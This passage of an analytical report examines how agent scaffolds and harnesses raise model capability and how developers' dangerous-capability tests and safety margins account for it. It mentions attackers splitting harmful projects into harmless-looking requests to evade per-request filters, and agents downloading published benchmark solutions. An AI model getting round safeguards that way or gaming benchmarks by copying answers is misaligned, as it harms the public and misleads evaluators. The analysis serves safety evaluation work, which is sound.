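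Their example of an agent scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), in which a model proposes several next steps, tries them, reflects on its failures and continues from the most promising step. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS beat the newer GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. That exceeds both the fourfold trigger and the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, although LATS did not change GPT-3.5's effective compute.

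LATS required no extra training, but at run time it used up to about 80 times the computation of a single answer. It explored up to eight levels of steps, with five options at each level and two model calls per option (8 × 5 × 2).

For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Davidson and colleagues instead used a trend to estimate the gain. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompts, so they treated 15 points as equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. LATS scored 71 and a simpler scaffold scored 32, a difference of 39 points, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 400 (10^(39/15)). They called this estimate very uncertain because only two models define the trend. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

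The paper's main estimates vary widely by type of enhancement:

| Type | Examples | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | search engine, web browser, retrieval of stored text | over 13 to over 43, but almost none on some tests | 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 times |
| Prompting | solved examples, step-by-step reasoning | over 9 to over 26, lower on some tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
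| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | a second model that rates candidate answers | about 6 to over 26 | 0.001% to 0.45% | 1 to 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | cleaned science papers, human ratings | about 5 to over 3,900, but none on some tests | 0.04% to 10% | no increase |

Most of the gains were above 5. The figure of 3,900 is a poor guide to capability because it measures how often people preferred a model's answers, which is what the fine-tuning aimed to improve.

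The low costs matter for triggers because many customers could afford to make an old model more capable in ways the developer had not anticipated. The paper puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost about $5,000, and writing a scaffold requires no training.

### Why these estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and one of their checks shows why. They first estimated that, on many tests, asking a model to reason step by step improved its performance as much as multiplying its training compute by more than nine. That estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size, making it weaker than it should have been and too easy for a smaller model to match. When they used other models, the multiplier fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven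 of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. The tests used with these other models were also less mathematical, which explains part of the drop.

The same problem can make gains look absurdly large. If extra training compute barely improves a test score, even a modest enhancement appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. For one maths benchmark, a fitted trend implied that better fine-tuning data and majority voting helped as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 million. The paper acknowledges that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

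Published results may also exaggerate the benefits, because researchers tend to test a new method where it works well. And a developer can't simply multiply the gains from several enhancements. According to the paper, two enhancements with gains of 10 each would probably combine to give much less than 100 on the same task, though there was too little data to check.

The compute-equivalent gain has no meaningful value for agent scaffolds on tasks that require running code or browsing the web. A bare language model can do neither, so no amount of training compute would let it match the same model in a scaffold. The paper gives no estimate for two of its three scaffolding entries, for lack of data, and suggests comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. Later researchers have mostly done that, and they report their results in percentage points.

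### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent difference between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple but unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

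With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing long sessions, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the history when a session gets too long. OpenAI calls this compression "compaction".

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the same setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by at least 36 points.

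| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize gives one score per setting and no margin of error. With the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, which is odd and suggests the individual scores are not very stable. But the Provider Adapter scored higher at every setting, by much more than one would expect from chance.

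OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI tested the two settings together and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

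Neither result shows a scaffold improving over time, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, when ARC Prize first tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test for dangerous capabilities, leaving out these settings would have been under-elicitation, which a developer could have avoided by testing the model as it already ran in its products. ARC Prize left them out for a good reason, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer that wants to know the most its own model can do.

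It is also easy to mistake a better harness for a better model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Changing the model with the harness held fixed accounted for 54.9 points of the apparent 92.1-point gain. The other 37.2 came from changing Astra's harness and reasoning setting.

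### Comparisons of complete coding agents

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no clear advantage for companies' coding agents over the simpler scaffolds that testers build, even though companies have put a lot of work into these agents. The comparison used METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model in ReAct, a basic act-and-observe loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them before one is carried out. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

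This does not rule out a moderate difference. The researcher thought small changes to the commercial agents, such as prompting them not to give up early, might improve their results somewhat. Codex also seemed badly suited to working without a user, since GPT-5 often ended by offering further help. A version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the task length.

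A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) measured both in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the coding agents Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a terminal and does nothing to manage a long session. They ran each combination of model and agent one to three times, with the same tasks, the same step limit and no internet access. Time limits and maximum reply lengths were not the same for all three agents.

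On 45 of the hardest tasks, two runs of the same agent typically had different outcomes on 13% of tasks. Switching to another agent also changed 13% of outcomes, while switching to another model changed 26%. On 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

Some models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two agents by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A tester who measured only one model or one set of tasks could have reached the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

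Other researchers have also found that the choice of scaffold affects cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three agents on 50 terminal tasks, once each. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on a harder set of software tasks and also found a larger effect on cost than on accuracy for models with publicly available weights.

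### Old and new versions of the same scaffold

Most of these studies compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, but measuring how quickly a test result goes out of date requires comparing an old scaffold with a newer one on the same model.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, using the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens as earlier ones but did not solve significantly more tasks, although releases with many new features did tend to solve more.

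Liu and Han ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 5, in which they replaced the current version of Claude Code with one from a year earlier. The number of tasks the model solved, out of the 45 hardest, changed by at most one. But they calculate that a test with 45 tasks would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time, so the result is only limited evidence that the two versions perform alike.

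These results suggest that if a developer tests a model on software tasks with a good coding agent in January, routine updates to that agent will probably not overturn the result by June. They are weaker evidence about scaffolds built to get the highest possible score. Companies that make coding agents also care about speed, convenience and security, and a new release may improve those without helping the model solve more tasks.

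Deliberate attempts to improve a scaffold have produced clearer gains. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who built a system that automatically revised a scaffold based on its results, starting with only a terminal. Long-term memory added 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, better tools added 3.3, and other software between the model and its tools added 2.2. The revised prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. The finished scaffold also helped models from four families. If software can search for better scaffolds by itself, gains may come faster than they did when people wrote every release.

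### A study that found larger effects

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on several benchmarks. They found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in AI methods cuts the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

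This seems to contradict Liu and Han, who found that changing the model affected twice as many outcomes as changing the agent. The findings differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost, so a scaffold that reached the same score much more cheaply counted as a large effect. They also compared specialised scaffolds with a single general one, which would exaggerate the gains if that general scaffold was weak. Liu and Han compared three finished products that people use for the same kind of work.

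The leaderboard results also varied by task. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, which tests general research questions, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some scaffolds may be so closely fitted to their own benchmark that they would help little on other tasks.

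### Separating the scaffold from training and run-time budget

A new scaffold often arrives together with a larger budget for computation at run time. To tell the two effects apart, a tester needs to run both scaffolds with both budgets. Suppose a model gets these scores on a set of hacking tasks:

| | Old budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 20% | 35% |
| New scaffold | 30% | 50% |

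The larger budget adds 15 points even with the old scaffold, and the new scaffold then adds another 15. With the old budget, the new scaffold adds only 10. If the tester had measured only the first and last combinations, the new scaffold would have appeared to add all 30 points. For safety, the 50% is still the figure that matters if an attacker could afford the larger budget, but a developer can use the breakdown to decide what to change in its next test.

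The LATS estimate has this problem because it compares a single ordinary answer with a search that used 80 times as much computation. Some of the gain probably came from the additional attempts, which can have a large effect on their own. Davidson and colleagues found that having AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's programming system, generate 1,000 times as many candidate programs improved its results more than using 100 times as much training compute would have.

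The recent studies better separate the effect of the scaffold from that of a larger token budget. METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both scaffolds, then quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and saw almost no change. On ARC-AGI-3, the better harness, the Provider Adapter, used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, so a larger budget cannot explain its advantage.

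The effect of training is harder to remove, because training influences how much a scaffold helps. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. In related work that Liu and Han describe, models fine-tuned with one scaffold lost up to 29 points when switched to another, while models without that fine-tuning varied much less. A tester could mistake such a loss for evidence that the second scaffold was bad.

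A developer can also train its models to work well with its own agent. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may benefit from this, because Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. Liu and Han found little sign of such a benefit with Claude Opus 5.5. It scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two agents on the larger set of tasks, but the lead was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

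### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

On software tasks, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less for the latest models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of software problems ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold, though the scores came from different teams, so some of the difference may have other causes. With Liu and Han's three agents, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% to 95.1% on the larger set and solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks. Better models have also brought large gains without a more elaborate scaffold. The same survey reports that scores with mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

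A plausible reason is that early scaffolds told a model to make a plan, check its work and try again after a mistake, and newer models do much of this without being told. They can also write some of their own tools. When ARC Prize tested Astra with a harness that let it run code, the model wrote programs to read the game board, search for routes and predict how guards would move.

But the high scores leave little room for improvement. A scaffold cannot add more than 5 points to a score of 95%, however much it would help with harder work. The results on the 45 hardest tasks are therefore more informative, but 45 tasks are too few to detect small gains.

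On ARC-AGI-3, one of the most capable models available gained at least 36 points from a different harness, which is the main evidence that scaffolding remains important. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from enhancements than smaller ones, because small models could not use tools or reasoning techniques well. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay as important as they are now or become more important, though they call this a personal view.

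The two sets of results are consistent if newer models need less guidance but still depend on what the software lets them do. A capable model can make its own plan if the prompt lacks one, but it cannot recover reasoning that a harness has deleted or run a program without a terminal. Liu and Han describe an extreme case from another study, in which an agent scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In the comparisons that found small differences, every agent gave the model what it needed for the task.

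If this is right, a developer should worry more about an old scaffold that lacks something essential than about one that lacks only the latest refinements. Lacking something essential may also matter more on longer tasks, because a model must store more information over days of work than over an hour.

### From a general benchmark to a dangerous capability

None of these studies separately reports how much a scaffold improves performance on hacking or weapons-related tasks. A developer that sees a gain on a general benchmark therefore has to judge whether the same gain would appear on the tasks in its framework.

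How much a better scaffold adds depends on why the model was failing. Suppose a model finds a weakness in a computer system, forgets it two hours later and starts again. A scaffold with better memory would probably help it with hacking as well as with software repair. If the model instead remembers the weakness but lacks the skill to exploit it, better memory would raise its score on long software tasks but do little for its hacking. A large gain on general tasks is therefore a good reason to repeat the dangerous-capability test, but it cannot replace the test or predict its result.

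Some benchmark gains come from copying published solutions rather than from greater ability. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. After they blocked the source, it solved only 237 of those tasks. An attacker could look up answers online too, but only if someone had already published them.

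A better scaffold can also show little gain on a benchmark because the model already solves nearly every task. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 when it runs in Claude Code, so a new scaffold could add at most 0.6 percentage points there. The same scaffold might still greatly raise the success rate on an attack that the model now completes one time in five.

Averages across models are also the wrong measure for a safety decision, because an attacker would choose whichever scaffold works best with the model at hand and could run it more than once. Suppose a model passes 50% of tasks in each of two runs, and the runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as they typically did in Liu and Han's hardest set. The model then passes 56.5% of tasks at least once. Switching to a second scaffold for the second run would give about the same result, unless that scaffold suits the model unusually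 well or provides something the first one lacked.

A tested model may also lack tools that have nothing to do with software repair. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which researchers connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web and to liquid-handling laboratory equipment. The system could look up a procedure, write code for the equipment and synthesise several substances. A comparison of coding agents would not have measured that gain, because neither a better prompt nor a longer memory would have let the model mix chemicals.

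## Scaffolding in the tests themselves, and the safety margin

A developer can prepare for scaffolds that do not exist yet by equipping the model so well in the first test that later scaffolds add little, or by leaving a safety margin large enough to cover what they add.

### What testers give the model

Anthropic's most concrete standards come from its first policy, in 2023, and cover tests of whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. Testers would train the model to use a computer, on tasks similar but not identical to those in the test. They would also train it to be as helpful as possible so that it would not refuse. The model would then work at an internet-connected command line. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of run-time computation, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours.

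Two of the rules dealt with weak scaffolds. Testers had to raise the $1,000 budget to allow for known improvements they had not yet implemented. A person also had to read the records of the attempts and summarise why the model failed. If the model kept giving up early or got stuck in a loop, the scaffold might be at fault, and the testers could change it.

By May 2025, Anthropic had replaced these details with a standard based on what a realistic attacker could do. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, and at a minimum they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. For scaffolding, they only had to "consider the possible performance increase". A tester could meet that requirement by estimating the gain instead of building the scaffold, but measured gains vary so widely that an estimate is a poor substitute.

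OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Its testers use the most capable system settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They match the rest of the testing to the access they expect attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This approach makes sense if unreleased weights stay secret, but someone who steals the weights of a model tested only as a hosted service can fine-tune it in ways the testers may not have tried.

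In April 2026, Google added run-time computation to the list of things its testers should supply, alongside scaffolding. It also made what testers supply depend on the specific threat. For instance, testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks might require different scaffolding from testing whether it can help with laboratory work.

| | Scaffolds in the test | Fine-tuning | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
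| Anthropic, 2023 | the best Anthropic knows of | yes, within 1% of training cost | may have stolen the weights |
| Anthropic, 2025 | testers "consider" their effect | basic fine-tuning at a minimum | realistic, may have stolen the weights |
| OpenAI, 2025 | the best available at the time | depends on the attacker's expected access | the adversary in the threat model |
| Google, 2026 | suited to the threat, including systems people will probably build | "other augmentations" | the actor in each risk scenario |

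The EU Code requires companies' tests to match both what people intent on misuse could realistically do and how people will probably use the model, including with scaffolds already in use with similar models. Including those scaffolds is a practical way to look ahead, because customers will usually connect a new model to the agents they already have, and testers can try those agents before release.

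### The limit to "widely accessible" techniques

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. Anthropic defined these as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The company also left some safety margin in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stole it and improved it in the months after testing.

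Some limit is necessary, since a group with unlimited money could retrain the model into a different one. In 2023 Anthropic set the limit at 1% of the training cost. For a $50 million training run, that is $500,000, which a criminal group might be able to afford. For a $1 billion run, it is $10 million. A limit based on the attacker's means has the advantage of not rising with the cost of training.

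But it suits some thresholds better than others. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned people with basic technical backgrounds who wanted to make weapons, and they would probably rely on public tools. The next concerned state weapons programmes with expert teams, which could build their own infrastructure.

The "widely accessible" limit is least suitable for automated AI research. One threshold in that area was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the scaffolds that matter most for this are the ones Anthropic's own staff use. If those are confidential, they are not widely accessible, so the standard did not require testers to use them, though Anthropic's testers probably would have anyway.

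Google treats AI research separately for a similar reason. It warns that in most areas, outsiders may put much more effort than its testers into getting dangerous results from a model, so its tests need to be conservative. But it does not expect anyone to work harder than it does at using models for AI research, so it can learn from its own researchers' progress.

Access also changes with time, since a scaffold that one company keeps secret in January can be free software by June. It is unclear whether its release would count as a "surprising" advance. If it did, the gain would fall outside what Anthropic had to rule out, and only a new test would reveal it.

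### How much a margin can absorb

To work out how large a margin has to be, it helps to put everything in the same unit. The 2023 buffer was a multiple of effective compute, and the compute-equivalent gain expresses a better scaffold in the same terms. Let

- B be the buffer, the multiple of effective compute between the alarm and the dangerous level
- G be the growth in effective compute since the last test
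- E be the compute-equivalent gain from enhancements since that test

Call the dangerous level D. The alarm is then at D / B. Suppose a model was just below the alarm when the developer last tested it. With more training and better enhancements, its successor performs like a model at G × E × D / B. It stays at or below D only if

G × E ≤ B

Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x and tested after every 4x rise. If a model's weights do not change, G is 1, so enhancements can add up to 6x before the model becomes dangerous. If a successor has almost reached its next test, G is nearly 4, which leaves about 6 / 4 = 1.5x for enhancements.

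Training could continue during the tests, which would use up part of that 1.5x. If effective compute grew by another 1.2x in that time, enhancements could add no more than 6 / (4 × 1.2) = 1.25x.

The table compares the gains in the previous section with both limits. The first two rows use Anthropic's informal estimate that enhancements are equivalent to tripling training compute each year. The other rows use figures from Davidson and colleagues.

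| Gain since the last test | Size | Unchanged model (up to 6x) | Successor close to its next test (up to 1.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| three months at 3x a year | 1.3x | within the margin | within the margin |
| six months at 3x a year | 1.7x | within the margin | too large |
| step-by-step reasoning, on seven of eight tests in a second check | 1.2x to 2x | within the margin | depends on the test |
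| most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey | above 5x | depends on the enhancement | too large |
| the LATS agent scaffold | above 10x | too large | too large |

A 6x buffer therefore covers about 20 months of gradual improvement in an unchanged model, at a rate of 3x a year. For the successor, the 1.5x runs out in 4.4 months. Anthropic's original three-month interval fitted within that limit, provided that its testers used the newest techniques each time, but its later six-month interval would not have. Combining a 4x rule with a six-month rule would require a buffer of about 6.9x (4 × 1.73). Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision that lengthened the interval, so it never formally broke this condition, but less frequent testing does call for a larger margin.

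These figures assume the worst case, in which the model starts just below the alarm. If it started at a third of the alarm level, enhancements could add as much as 18x to an unchanged model and 4.5x to its successor. Most models a developer tests may well be further below the alarm than that, especially in the early years of a framework.

The calculation also assumes that the last test missed nothing. If the testers overlooked a technique worth 2x, the unchanged model could gain only another 3x before reaching the dangerous level, and the successor could pass that level before its next test without any new enhancement (4 × 2 = 8, which is more than 6). Good elicitation therefore matters even to a developer with a generous margin.

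The formula multiplies gains from training by gains from enhancements, which assumes the two are independent. But a scaffold that gives the tested model a 1.4x gain might give a larger successor a 2x gain. The gains in the table also come from general benchmarks, not hacking or weapons tasks. A developer can't compare a gain in percentage points with a 6x buffer unless it knows how quickly scores rise with training compute.

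### From a multiple to a pass mark

Tests produce task scores, so Anthropic had to convert its 6x buffer into a score threshold. In the tests of autonomous replication, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher. The model reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described this threshold as conservative and chose it to create the buffer.

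This scoring rule leaves more room for scaffolding gains than it appears to. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of passing each task (1 − 0.93^10), so the alarm could go off while the model still fails more than nine attempts in ten. A scaffold that makes an unreliable model reliable should therefore cause few surprises. But a model that always fails because it lacks a necessary tool scores zero, however many attempts it gets.

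The tasks also provided some margin because they were simpler steps towards surviving and spreading in the real world. In 2025, Anthropic applied the same idea to AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out both of its research thresholds. Testers can understand this kind of margin without a scaling law. Once models can do the easier tasks, the margin disappears and testers have to measure the dangerous ability directly.

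None of this shows that passing half the tasks corresponds to a 6x buffer. Anthropic listed only five placeholder tasks, so the mark was three passes. A single extra pass would move a model from 40% to 60%, so the scale is too coarse to distinguish a 6x buffer from a 3x one.

### Early warnings and alert thresholds

Google built its safety margin into its "early warning evaluations", which it designs to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. In 2024, Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass these tests before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of that level. It also aimed to test models at every 6x increase in effective compute.

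When the buffer and the interval are both 6x, the condition leaves a successor 6 / 6 = 1x, or no room for unexpected enhancements. Google's position was somewhat better than this because it treated 6x as a minimum distance. It also counted reasonably foreseeable scaffolding as part of a model's capabilities, so its testers should already have allowed for the gains they could predict.

Having two separate limits created another gap. Suppose a new model has 5x the effective compute of the last one tested, and two months of fine-tuning have added the equivalent of 1.3x more. Neither limit has been reached, but the combined increase is 6.5x, enough to pass the critical level if the buffer was exactly 6x.

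Google no longer gives a figure. For each Critical Capability Level (CCL), it sets alert thresholds "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next assessment. Test scores, expert judgement and other information can all trigger an alert. If a model is dangerous at 40% on a set of tasks, and staff expect scores to rise by at most 12 points before the next assessment, the alert threshold should be at 28%. If they expect a faster rise of up to 18 points, it should be at 22%.

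This is a more sensible way to set a margin than choosing a number once, because the margin grows with progress. To use it, staff need to know roughly when the next assessment will be. Google now reassesses later versions of a model only after a material change, and a customer's scaffold does not count as a later version. An unchanged model might therefore never be reassessed, and the margin would then have to cover every scaffold anyone builds while the model is in use.

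When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and makes a response plan, usually with stronger safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, staff may instead change the alert threshold. In version 3.0, Google mentioned only extra assessment processes as an alternative for models still quite far from it.

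Changing an alert is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But it reduces the safety margin if staff misjudge the distance, and they would be making that judgement just after an alarm. Anthropic's first policy similarly let the company write a new test if it found that the existing one left a buffer greater than 6x, but the company had to update the policy before training continued.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has such a margin. For its automated tests, OpenAI chooses scores in advance that indicate a model "may have reached" a capability threshold, so the scores seem to be set at the dangerous level rather than below it. OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed dangers). A margin improves recall but lowers precision, because it flags models that are not yet dangerous. OpenAI says its assessments account for uncertainty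 about future scaffolds but doesn't say how much allowance it makes.

OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. This gives it some extra time, but only if staff foresee the crossing.

### Forecasts instead of a fixed buffer

After Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, it relied partly on the informal forecasts that its staff made in each comprehensive assessment.

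Unlike a fixed multiple, a forecast can account for why a model fails and which tools are being developed. Suppose two models both score 25% on a set of tasks where a score of 40% would indicate a dangerous capability. The first fails because it loses track of its earlier work, and several groups are developing better memory tools. The second fails because it doesn't know enough chemistry. A forecaster would expect a better scaffold to help the first model much more, and would want a wider safety margin for it.

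The policy did not define how low the probability had to be. If staff estimated a 10% chance that the first model would reach 40% within six months, executives could disagree about whether that was low enough. The forecast also ended at the next expected round of testing, so if that round was late, the company was relying on an estimate beyond the period it covered. Anthropic itself said that estimating the effects of later modification or theft was "very difficult given the state of research today".

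The EU Code takes a similar approach but makes the margin compulsory. When a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must include a safety margin appropriate to each risk. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation during it, and the possibility that safeguards fail or are bypassed. The first two cover the quantities in the formula above, but the Code does not give a multiple or a method of calculation. The AI Office can ask a company to justify its margin, but it has no standard figure to compare it with.

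Companies can also forecast when their future models will become more dangerous. The August draft of the example framework by METR (2025) includes a section on estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. Such estimates help a company prepare safeguards in time, but they don't show how much a model already on sale will gain from a new scaffold. A company that forecasts only its next model could overlook those gains.

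### Whether a margin can be measured

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It said that "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

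Such predictions are hard. Suppose the alarm is at 30% and the dangerous level is 40%. To find the buffer, a developer has to know how much more training compute it takes to gain those 10 points.

| Points gained for each 4x in training compute | Implied buffer |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7.2x |
| 10 | 4.0x |
| 13 | 2.9x |

A developer with only a few comparable models could easily be uncertain by this much, so its supposed 6x buffer might be only 3x. It also has to extrapolate, because it has no model at the dangerous level to test and is trying to avoid building one without the right protections.

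There is still a good case for margins. From the first day, a margin covers even gains the developer never hears about, while a new test covers only gains from scaffolds that already exist and that testers include. The developer also does not need to know the exact gain, only that it is smaller than the margin. The comparisons of coding agents suggest that routine updates add little once a scaffold has the essential tools. If testers supply those tools, the margin has to cover only later refinements, and a rough figure may be good enough.

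On this view, testers can give the model a terminal, persistent memory and web access during elicitation, because they know that attackers will have them. The safety margin can allow for scaffolding that doesn't exist yet, such as a search technique developed next year.

The objection that nobody can measure the margin is more serious when a developer uses the margin to justify testing less often. An executive may mistake a claimed 6x margin for a measured one. If the real margin is 2.9x, a successor at nearly 4x could be dangerous even without a scaffold.

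A developer could respond to uncertainty by making the margin larger, but this is burdensome. To leave a successor room for a tenfold gain such as the one from LATS, a developer with a 4x testing interval would need a 40x buffer. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustrative example, effective compute takes about 20 months to grow 40x, compared with about 10 months for 6x. The warning would therefore come about ten months earlier. The developer would have to apply stronger safeguards, or stop, while its models were still well short of danger, and competitors with smaller margins would not have to do the same.

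A cheaper response is to measure past gains. A developer could take a model it tested a year ago and run the same dangerous tasks with the best scaffold now available. If the score rose from 22% to 31%, a year of better scaffolding would have added nine points, and a five-point margin for a similar period would be too small. One result would not predict the next breakthrough, but several, for different models and kinds of task, would at least give the developer evidence for setting the margin. The developer could also learn whether an old model that is still on sale has become dangerous.

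### After a model passes a threshold

A safety margin helps only while a model is below a threshold. It stops helping once the model has crossed the threshold or, in practice, once the developer can't rule out that it has. At that point, version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the level after that. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk, even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold.

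From then on, the relevant margin is the distance to the next threshold. Between the two thresholds, a better scaffold may still make the model more harmful, and the risk depends on how well the safeguards work. For models on sale with level 3 safeguards, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence and show through expert testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It also had to monitor use and quickly fix newly discovered weaknesses. It would re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

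Scaffolds can weaken these safeguards too. An attacker might use one to split a harmful project into small requests that each look harmless, and a filter that checks one request at a time could miss the pattern. A developer that assessed its safeguards against people typing questions would need to assess them again against an automated system.

If someone steals the weights, refusals and monitoring offer little protection, so security matters most. Anthropic's level 3 security standard did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning depends on the margin between the model's capabilities and the next threshold. If a new scaffold made the model useful to a state weapons programme, level 3 security would be too weak even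 though Anthropic had fully applied it.

Google asks for an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. For models at a critical level, it also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Its staff can consider how likely capabilities are to improve after the assessment. It would be sensible to include better scaffolds here, though Google says only that the assessment "could" take this factor into account. Google can also update its conclusions when monitoring or incidents reveal something new.

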